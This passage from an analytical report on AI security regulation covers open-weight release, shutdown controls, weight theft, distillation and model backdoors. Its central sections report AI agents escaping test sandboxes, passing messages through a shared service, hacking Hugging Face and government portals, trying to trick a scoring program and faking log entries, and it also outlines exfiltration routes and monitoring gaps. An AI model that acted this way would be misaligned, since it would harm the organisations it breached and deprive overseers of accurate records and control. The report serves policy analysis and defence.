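Supporters of open release don't generally deny that safeguards can be removed, but they argue that regulators can act on other parties. Tse and colleagues say the main remaining options are to regulate the platforms that distribute models and the companies that deploy them, and suggest that platforms could check who downloads a model. They are not neutral, since some of them work for Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models.

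Governments have used or considered such measures. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* reports that South Korea's data protection authority had the DeepSeek chatbot removed from the country's app stores in February 2025 over transfers of users' data, and allowed it back after the company addressed the problem. It also reports that the Trump administration has debated barring American companies from using Chinese models, which Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase use. A ban would probably stop companies like these, but not a person with a downloaded copy at home.

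Platforms are a weak point too. GitHub's answer to the FT suggests that a platform may decide the tools are legitimate. Tse and colleagues concede that a model's use restrictions often disappear when someone uploads an altered version. Gomes puts the number of public models on Hugging Face at more than two million by 2025, which is a lot for one platform to police.

The decision to release is therefore the last point at which a rule can bind the developer. Tse and colleagues would set the danger threshold lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because no later control will reduce the risk. For models in the middle range of risk, they recommend a staged release. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners first tried the model in controlled settings, then more users got access through an interface, and the company published the weights only after finishing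 its safety evaluations. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, another open-weight developer, recommends a similar approach, along with research into whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence. De Gregorio would restrict particular abilities and leave the rest of the model open, perhaps by licensing the components most useful for hacking, but admits this is technically challenging. A staged release also depends on keeping the weights secure until they are published, because an early theft would bypass the remaining stages.

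The main argument for openness is that it helps defenders. The best evidence comes from July 2026, when Hugging Face was investigating what OpenAI's models had done to its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first sent the attackers' commands to commercial hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines, so no attack data or stolen credentials had to leave its network. With it, the company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already using open-source models for this work when the two companies made contact.

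NVIDIA, which sells the chips that these models run on, cites the episode in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* when it asks policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that dozens of companies signed a letter backing open weights, and that Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, joined them but Anthropic had not.

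Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an attack, and says explicitly that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Operators of hosted models could fix part of the problem by loosening filters for vetted defenders, but a victim would have to arrange this in advance and would still be sending sensitive data to another company. This was a single incident, and an existing open model was good enough. It therefore supports keeping such models available, but is weak evidence for publishing the most capable ones.

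Gomes argues that restricting open models pushes their users towards unsupervised channels and foreign providers, where regulators see less. This is plausible for businesses and governments that can't afford to train their own model. It is less convincing for someone who wants a weapon, since nobody was supervising that person's downloaded copy before the restrictions.

Both sides mostly accept that a developer can't control a published model, but they disagree about whether the benefits are worth the loss of control. The answer probably differs by subject. With biological weapons, filtering has had some success and ordinary defenders gain little from a model that can provide the details, so there is a good case for requiring developers to filter before release. With hacking, filtering would remove much of what made an open model useful to Hugging Face, so a single rule for all open-weight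 models would be wrong for at least one of these subjects.

### Securing the off switch

An operator can withdraw a hosted model. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back to an earlier version in April 2025 after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has had more than 3 million downloads a month. A legal power to order the shutdown of a hosted model depends on the operator's own systems to carry out the command.

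An intruder could block the shutdown command, so that a dangerous model keeps running, or issue it and cut off every customer. Anthropic's shutdown of two models after the US order in June gives an idea of the scale of such a cutoff. A forged order that staff believed, or a hijacked administrator account, could have done the same. The more hospitals or banks rely on a model, the more an attacker gains by turning it off.

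A switch that one person can press alone works quickly in an emergency but is easy to misuse. Operators can ease this trade-off by dividing the authority among several keyholders. Suppose, with invented figures, that each keyholder has a 10% chance of being unreachable when needed and a 2% chance that an attacker has taken over their credentials.

| Keys required | Switch can't be used when needed | Attacker can use the switch |
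|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 2 of 2 | 19% | 0.04% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.12% |

Requiring any two of three keys makes both kinds of failure less likely than relying on a single keyholder. If each keyholder independently has a chance *x* of failing, in either sense, the chance that at least two of the three fail is 3*x*² − 2*x*³, which is much smaller than *x* when *x* is small. As with layered safeguards, much of this advantage disappears if the keyholders share a weakness, such as a single login system.

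When a filter stops responding, the server can either let requests through unfiltered or refuse them all until the filter works again. If it lets them through, a required safeguard may be gone without anyone noticing, whereas refusing them allows anyone who can crash the filter to cause an outage. For the most dangerous subjects, refusing seems better, because customers complain at once and the operator finds out. The operator could limit the disruption by sending requests to a less capable model in the meantime.

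The shutdown command also has to reach every copy of the model the operator runs, including the internal versions without safeguards. AI agents with permission to run code on the machines hosting those copies should not be able to change the command. An operator can't be sure that any of this works without testing it, so it would need to rehearse a shutdown on part of the service. A regulator with the power to order a shutdown could reasonably ask to see the results.

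## AI agents that left their test environments

To find out how well a model can hack, a developer has to let it hack something. Developers normally run these tests in a *sandbox*, a virtual computer with no open connection to the internet or to the company's other machines. OpenAI runs them without the filters that keep its public models from dangerous hacking, so it relies on the sandbox's isolation to keep the model from hacking real systems.

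A rule that requires tests for dangerous abilities assumes that the test environment stays isolated. If the isolation fails, the test can cause the harm that the rule is meant to prevent. The result may also be wrong, since a model with internet access can look up how to pass. OpenAI ran into both problems in July 2026.

Complete isolation is hard to maintain because many tasks need extra software. OpenAI let its agents install software through a service on its own network, and that service could reach the internet to fetch new packages. Agents in separate tests shared the service and used it to get out of their test environments.

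### From the first notes to the break-in

OpenAI later traced the incident to 8 May. It had given an agent in a training run a spreadsheet task that depended on web files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried and failed to get out through the software service. On 12 May, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service worked as a message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet.

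Staff saw parts of this as it happened. One team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a hacking test. They saw that the agents were using the software service to exchange messages and move around the network, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI then took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it knew about. It resumed testing on 7 July.

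By the next day, agents had found another way to exchange messages and another way onto the internet. On 10 July one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed in public. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to break into the company. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Fortune (2026), they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name.

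Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI discovered its agents' involvement soon afterwards, partly by luck. Agents had also attacked OpenAI's internal systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its models were probably responsible, and told the public a day later.

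Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, blames inadequate monitoring, which is a fair explanation for July. In June, however, the monitoring worked and staff let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise describes some warnings that OpenAI missed and others it failed to act on. A law that only required monitoring would probably not have prevented the break-in. Someone must also have the duty to stop a test when an agent leaves its bounds, and enough authority to do so even when stopping is expensive.

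### What the August reports found

OpenAI published its technical report and a summary on 26 August. On the same day, two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's report did not include the number of agents involved in the attack, but the company called METR's figure accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

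The investigators also revised the usual explanation of the attack, which Fortune (2026) had reported in July, that the models were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up their message board, the agents could already produce the answer to any task. But a paper they had read about the test led them to expect that the scoring program would check how they had got the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

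For a regulator who relies on test results, this is worse than ordinary cheating. An agent could have passed a task without solving it, because OpenAI's scoring program checked only for the right answer. The agents also worked on falsifying the logs of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained faked entries. The fakes were small, but an auditor would use the same kind of record to decide whether a company had tested its model properly.

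OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of the incident to tasks that were too hard. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board, and some were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had also allowed the agents far more computation than its customers can use, and the agents rarely gave up.

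Training may have contributed to the breakout. In *reinforcement learning*, the developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. OpenAI found that during one training run for the model that led the attack, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and that the training rewarded this. The model was in training while the message board and the route to the internet were open. Weak isolation in May might therefore have helped produce the model that broke out in July. If so, securing the test network just before a test would have been too late.

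OpenAI also reports that its models are over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test when they run with the instructions and software of its public product. Its production review system flagged many of the dangerous actions when OpenAI ran it on some of the July logs. OpenAI produced these results itself, after it knew what to look for, and checking them was outside the scope of the independent investigation.

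That investigation had other limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July, so they didn't examine the spring warnings or the company's response. AI agents did much of the reading for them, often unreliably. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that, while drafting, they considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. The number of agents seems reliable because OpenAI accepts it, but the investigators' account of the motive is less certain because it depends on interpreting a huge volume of AI-written reasoning.

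CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considers the break-in as much a failure of alignment (its models did not pursue what it intended) as one of security. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone would prevent a repeat. They may be right, but a regulator can inspect a network connection much more easily than a model's tendencies, so a legal rule will probably have to start with isolation.

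### Other incidents in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was the largest of several cases that became public in 2026.

| Incident | What failed | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal, 19 June (OpenAI) | Limits on what an agent could do online; late detection | OpenAI's review of old logs | 83 days until OpenAI told the agency |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July (OpenAI) | A shared service with internet access; warnings not acted on | Hugging Face's disclosure, then OpenAI's investigation | Nine days from the start of the break-in until OpenAI told Hugging Face |
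| US government websites, summer (OpenAI) | Agents went beyond their instructions | OpenAI's disclosure on 25 September | Unclear |
| OpenAI's research network, 20 September | A configuration error | OpenAI's disclosure | Five days until OpenAI announced a pause |
| New South Wales government, about the start of October (OpenAI) | Not public | OpenAI's notification | Within 48 hours |

Defense One (2026) reports that the July breakouts involved both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who called the attack on Hugging Face "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier incidents.

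Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes an internal agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into another agency's portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

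OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, but the company waited until 10 September to email the agency that runs the portal. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and nobody raised the break-in. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff noticed it about 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but a duty to report also works only if the recipient reads reports promptly.

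The incidents on American government sites did less damage. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents found keys for retrieving Education Department data but gathered only public information. Other agents copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

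On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. Transformer calculates that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose this. OpenAI had already withdrawn the model from internal use, although no law required it to, and brought it back after improving the safeguards.

OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That combination may explain the attack's size, but it is a less convincing explanation for the whole series of incidents, since the Medicare agent was doing routine research and the September incident took only a configuration error.

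These cases are good evidence of weak isolation at OpenAI and suggest that Anthropic had trouble with it too. They provide little evidence that anyone has defeated a legal rule, partly because few rules applied. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, says that even the attack on Hugging Face would apparently not have been reportable under the AI safety laws of California, New York or Illinois. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notifying victims was voluntary, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

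Public knowledge of these incidents depends on which companies searched their logs and chose to disclose what they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, states that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and only a handful of those cases are public. A company that never searched its logs would disclose fewer incidents than OpenAI, so counting disclosed incidents is a bad way to compare developers' security.

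### Pauses, repairs and inquiries

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. It also paused some other training for two weeks. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

The September incident led OpenAI to pause again, this time halting training of its most capable models. It promised to resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October, so the 11-day pause began on 20 September, five days before the public heard of it. OpenAI announced the restart more than three weeks later, on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

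During the pause, OpenAI cut its training environments off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to escape from them. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them out of their sandboxes, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed. It found no route to the internet "that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out routes that take more effort. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

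In September, President Trump responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Australia went further and held a parliamentary inquiry, where Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, which draws on the BBC, he explained that staff had treated the Medicare break-in as a technical matter and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts. He said that OpenAI now monitors its tests in real time and will notify victims before it fully understands an incident, and that these changes were why New South Wales was notified quickly. At the same hearing, Anthropic said that it had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no similar break-in at an Australian government service.

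On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare case. It plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would require companies to report such incidents, and to create a regulator that can test models and impose significant penalties. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Medicare agent broke no current law and that the federal police opened no investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Companies that report promptly would get some protection from penalties. Without that protection, a developer that searched its old logs, as OpenAI did, would mostly be collecting evidence that could be used to penalise it.

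## Extracting weights, methods and personal data

After the July break-in, Hugging Face could replace the login credentials that OpenAI's agents had used, but it couldn't take back the four private code repositories they had downloaded. AI developers hold four kinds of information that outsiders might want to extract: a model's weights, the methods behind it, the abilities that a competitor can learn from its answers, and personal data. A measure that protects one of these often doesn't protect the others. For example, limiting a data centre's outgoing traffic makes it much harder to steal weights, but doesn't stop an engineer from describing a new training method to a friend.

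### Copying the weights

Someone who copies a model's weights gets the result of its training without paying for it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), illustrates the cost of training with the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported spending $5.6 million on computation for the final training run of its V3 model. That figure left out earlier research, and analysts put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

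The resulting file is small by comparison. According to ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026), the open-weight model Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, but K3 illustrates how much storage a model can require. At one byte per weight, it would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a consumer external hard drive.

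Copying a file of *S* bytes over a network takes 8*S*/*B* seconds, where *B* is the bandwidth available to the thief in bits per second. For 2.8 terabytes, the times are as follows.

| Outgoing bandwidth | Time to copy the model |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 37 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 6.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 2.6 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 26 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 259 days |

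Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) explain why these differences matter in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A fast theft is over before anyone can intervene. If it takes days or weeks, a security team has a chance to notice and stop it. If it takes months or years, the model may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it.

Limiting outgoing traffic slows the theft of model weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends a hardware-enforced cap based on the model's size, so that a theft would take too long even if nobody detected it. This is a big advantage over an alarm, which requires someone to respond. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced limits on outgoing traffic.

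The cap has to cover all the machines that hold the weights, taken together. Rinberg and colleagues describe an intruder who controls 10,000 servers and has each send a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a model of K3's size, each server would send 280 megabytes, which takes less than four minutes even at 10 megabits per second.

A service that produces text can operate under a fairly low cap on outgoing data. A model writing a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, would send roughly 350 gigabytes a day, or an average of 32 megabits per second. Pictures and video need much more, so *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) suggests keeping the language model's servers physically separate from those that send users the finished product. As the paper's title implies, a thief may also be able to compress the weights, so a developer should base its cap on the smallest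 copy worth stealing.

Even at 350 gigabytes a day, an intruder could copy out all of K3 in eight days. To keep customers from noticing, the intruder could hide the weights in answers that look normal. Rinberg and colleagues propose using separate, better protected machines to check whether the model would have produced each answer. In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, this left less than 0.5% of the traffic available for hiding stolen data. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model, at 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

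Under the same assumptions, extracting the weights of a model of K3's size would take 560 days. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by about two-thirds each year, a rival could by then train an equally good model with about a fifth of the original computation, so the theft would hardly be worthwhile.

This result depends on how busy the service is. With ten times the traffic, the theft would take 56 days. The researchers, one of whom works at Anthropic, tested only models that are small by frontier standards. Controls on network traffic also can't stop someone from stealing a backup or carrying a hard drive out of the building.

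Once a model is stolen, its developer can't limit access to the stolen copy, monitor its use or recall it. Theft also removes much of the effect of export controls. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, partly to limit what Chinese companies can train, and stealing a model would give them one trained on chips they couldn't legally buy. They would still need chips to run it, so the controls would also limit how many people could use it at once.

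### Methods in documents and people's heads

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term *algorithmic insights* for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new model design, a way of selecting training data or a method for running a finished model faster. A developer can keep its weights on a few servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and many employees need them to do their jobs.

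Even the most valuable methods can be easy to steal. Participants in the RAND study said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak in a casual conversation at a party. A 500-word description is about three kilobytes, roughly a billionth of the size of K3, so no practical limit on traffic would keep it from leaking.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who were most worried about spies who recruit employees, deceive them or just get them talking. The experts also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords or learn secrets from former employees. The main defence is to divide up the information so that few people know all of it. This hampers AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. The strictest measures in the report include travel restrictions and a ban on remote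 work. The experts mostly agreed that strong security was necessary and had significant drawbacks, but disagreed about when the benefits outweighed them. These are the opinions of a small group, and the report doesn't estimate the damage that any particular theft would do.

Secrecy of this kind could also make other rules less effective. If each employee sees only a small part of the work, a regulator that relies on employees to report unsafe conduct may receive fewer reports. RAND lists whistleblower protection among the more basic measures, and this protection would help if companies took it seriously.

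A thief can use stolen weights immediately, while applying a stolen method takes chips, data and engineers. But the method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. RAND gives the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers. Anyone who had stolen that technique before it was published could have made each of their later models much more helpful.

Stealing a method mainly weakens rules based on compute, but leaves the filters and monitoring on existing models in place. A method that halves the computation needed for a given ability lets a company under export controls get twice as much out of its chips. It may also let a developer stay below a notification threshold with a model that would otherwise have exceeded it.

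Methods have leaked from AI companies. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed the company's technology, but not into the systems that held its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, and the break-in became widely known only when Metz (2024) reported it in the New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets*. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology.

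### Learning from a model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Companies often use this technique to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query Claude. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two senators. According to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, Anthropic claimed in September that Moonshot had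 secretly forwarded its customers' questions to Claude, presented the answers as its own and probably trained on them.

| Accused company | Anthropic's claim | Date of claim |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges with Claude | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges, 25,000 fake accounts | June 2026 |
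| Moonshot | Nearly 300,000 customer requests, 5,380 fraudulent accounts | September 2026 |

The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and call distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

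When TechInformed covered the February accusations, it reported that none of the three companies had responded. Moonshot declined to comment on the September accusations. China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusations in a July 2026 statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, and argues that distillation is widespread in both countries.

Anthropic's claim that these companies used Claude on a large scale seems fairly credible. It says it traced accounts through internet addresses and other request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. However, Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records, and it has a commercial interest in limiting cheaper competitors.

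The claim that distillation explains the Chinese models' success is weaker. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, DeepSeek got about 150 million tokens from Claude. That is tiny next to the trillions used to pre-train a large model, though it might still be useful in post-training, which uses much less data. The American agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both came out later. RAND attributes DeepSeek's efficiency at least partly to better methods.

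Kimi K3 is the subject of a similar dispute. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build it. ASCII.jp notes doubts that this was possible in the 15 days between Fable's release on 1 July and K3's preview. However, Fable 5 had also been briefly available in June, before the US order. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers saw no evidence for the accusation, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

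Unauthorised distillation doesn't require breaking into a server. The developer's computers work as intended and send answers to an account that appears to belong to a normal customer. The companies doing this evade the identity check, often through resellers. According to Anthropic, one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that export controls don't currently cover large-scale unauthorised distillation.

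Limits on outgoing traffic don't help either. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, all the answers that Alibaba allegedly collected in three months would come to about 115 gigabytes, or little more than one gigabyte a day. A developer can look for thousands of similar questions arriving from many accounts, as Anthropic does. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, finds that American firms also help supply the data that trains Chinese models, so fake accounts are only part of the problem.

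The three agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make those answers less useful for training. This might work, but it could interfere with testing. If an auditor's questions are numerous and repetitive, the developer's software might misclassify the auditor as a distiller and return altered answers. The auditor would then be judging a different system from the one ordinary customers use.

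Anthropic thinks a distilled model is also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible because the developer chooses which answers to train on and can leave out the refusals. Unlike theft of the weights, though, distillation transfers only some of a model's abilities, and the developer still has to train its own model.

### Personal data in models and messages

If a language model sees a passage often enough in training, it may learn to predict every word of it and can then reproduce it exactly. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that this is more common in larger models and for text repeated many times in the training data.

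Later that year, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They spent about $200 and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text, some with real people's contact details. The model rarely recited such text in normal use because OpenAI's conversational training had mostly hidden what it had memorised, without removing it.

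Newer models still memorise training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and got it to reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel. GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4% of the book. These results provide little evidence of how much personal data the models would reveal, because a famous book appears in many places online, whereas a private person's address may appear only once.

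Memorisation makes data protection law hard to apply. In the European Union, people can often demand that a company erase their personal data, but a company can't find and delete one person's address among billions of weights as easily as it can delete a row from a database. It can retrain the model without the address, which is expensive, or add a filter that keeps the address out of answers. A filter leaves the address in the weights, so the person's privacy depends on the security of the weights and of the developer's servers.

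In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board advised that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, and so falls outside data protection law, only if the likelihood of extracting that data, including through ordinary questions, is insignificant. A new extraction technique could therefore bring a model under the law after its release. If the weights contain personal data, stealing them is also a personal data breach.

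Users' messages are probably easier to exploit, since nobody has to extract them from a model. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, which made their contents visible to an American company. One user had uploaded Chinese surveillance data for analysis, including video from hundreds of cameras, some outside military facilities. NDTV Profit quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, as saying that the same conduct by an American company would be "a large privacy scandal". If Anthropic's account is right, those customers lost control of their data because the company they had trusted with it chose to forward it, and better protection against hackers wouldn't have prevented that.

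### Why so few thefts of weights are known

Although frontier models are very valuable, Alper states in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (Reuters, autumn 2026) that few thefts are known. The best-known leak was of Meta's first Llama model in March 2023. Meta had given the weights to approved researchers, and within about a week they were circulating online, with hardly any need for a break-in.

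One explanation is that people overstate the threat. Large transfers are risky, and the weights of good models are available for free. The distillation campaigns are also evidence against widespread theft, because a company that already had Claude's weights would have little reason to run thousands of fake accounts to query it. But this applies only to the accused companies, since an intelligence service might steal a model for its own use and not share it with them.

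The other explanation is that thefts happen without becoming public. A thief has reason to keep quiet, and the developer may not notice the theft because it still has its own copy. Break-ins can be detected late, and OpenAI only learned that its agents had broken into the Medicare portal when it reviewed old logs. Even when a company discovers a theft, it may not disclose it, just as OpenAI didn't disclose its 2023 break-in.

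The strength of the short record as evidence depends on the chance *d* that a theft becomes public. If *n* thefts have happened, and each becomes public independently of the others, the chance that none has become public is (1 − *d*)*ⁿ*. For three thefts, that chance is less than 1% if *d* is 80%, so having no known thefts would be good evidence that the three hadn't happened. If *d* is 20%, the chance is 51%, and having no known thefts would tell us very little. Nobody knows the true value of *d*, but OpenAI's record suggests it isn't close to 80%. The lack of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that the weights are safe, though it doesn't show that many thefts have happened either.

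Better information would have to come from the developers. In letters dated 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI how they protect their weights and about all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to access them. Because he asked about attempts, Khanna may learn more than he could from the public record of successful thefts. Alper reports that neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy immediately responded to requests for comment. As a member of the minority party, Khanna can't compel the companies to answer, and even complete answers would cover only the attempts the companies noticed.

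## Altering training data, code and models

An intruder with write access to a developer's systems can change the model that every customer uses, whereas a thief who copies the weights leaves the original unchanged. Attackers can sometimes alter a model without breaking in, because developers train on text that anyone can publish.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse (for example, less capable or more expensive to run), from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Developers would usually notice sabotage because they constantly measure performance. Subversion matters more for regulation because a subverted model can do well on every ordinary test.

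The crudest form of subversion is a constant political slant. Testers can find one by asking the model about politics many times, though they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A *backdoor* is harder to find because the hidden behaviour appears only in response to a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase or a sign that the model is working on government software. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a *secret loyalty*, in which the model pursues the attacker's interests across many situations, without a trigger, and conceals this. They think current models lack the awareness and independence for this but may gain them soon.

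### Where someone can alter a model

| Point | What an attacker changes | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Collected data | Web pages and public code that the developer copies | Anyone who can publish or edit there |
| Purchased data | Examples that an outside company writes or labels | That company's staff and contractors |
| Human ratings | Judgements about which answers are better | Paid raters, and users who rate answers |
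| Training code | Programs that filter the data and adjust the weights | Engineers, or someone using their accounts |
| Third-party software | Libraries and tools from outside the company | Their maintainers, or someone who hijacks their accounts |
| Stored weights | The model files | Staff, and any company that hosts the files |
| Updates after release | A new version of the model or of its standing instructions | Whoever can publish a release |

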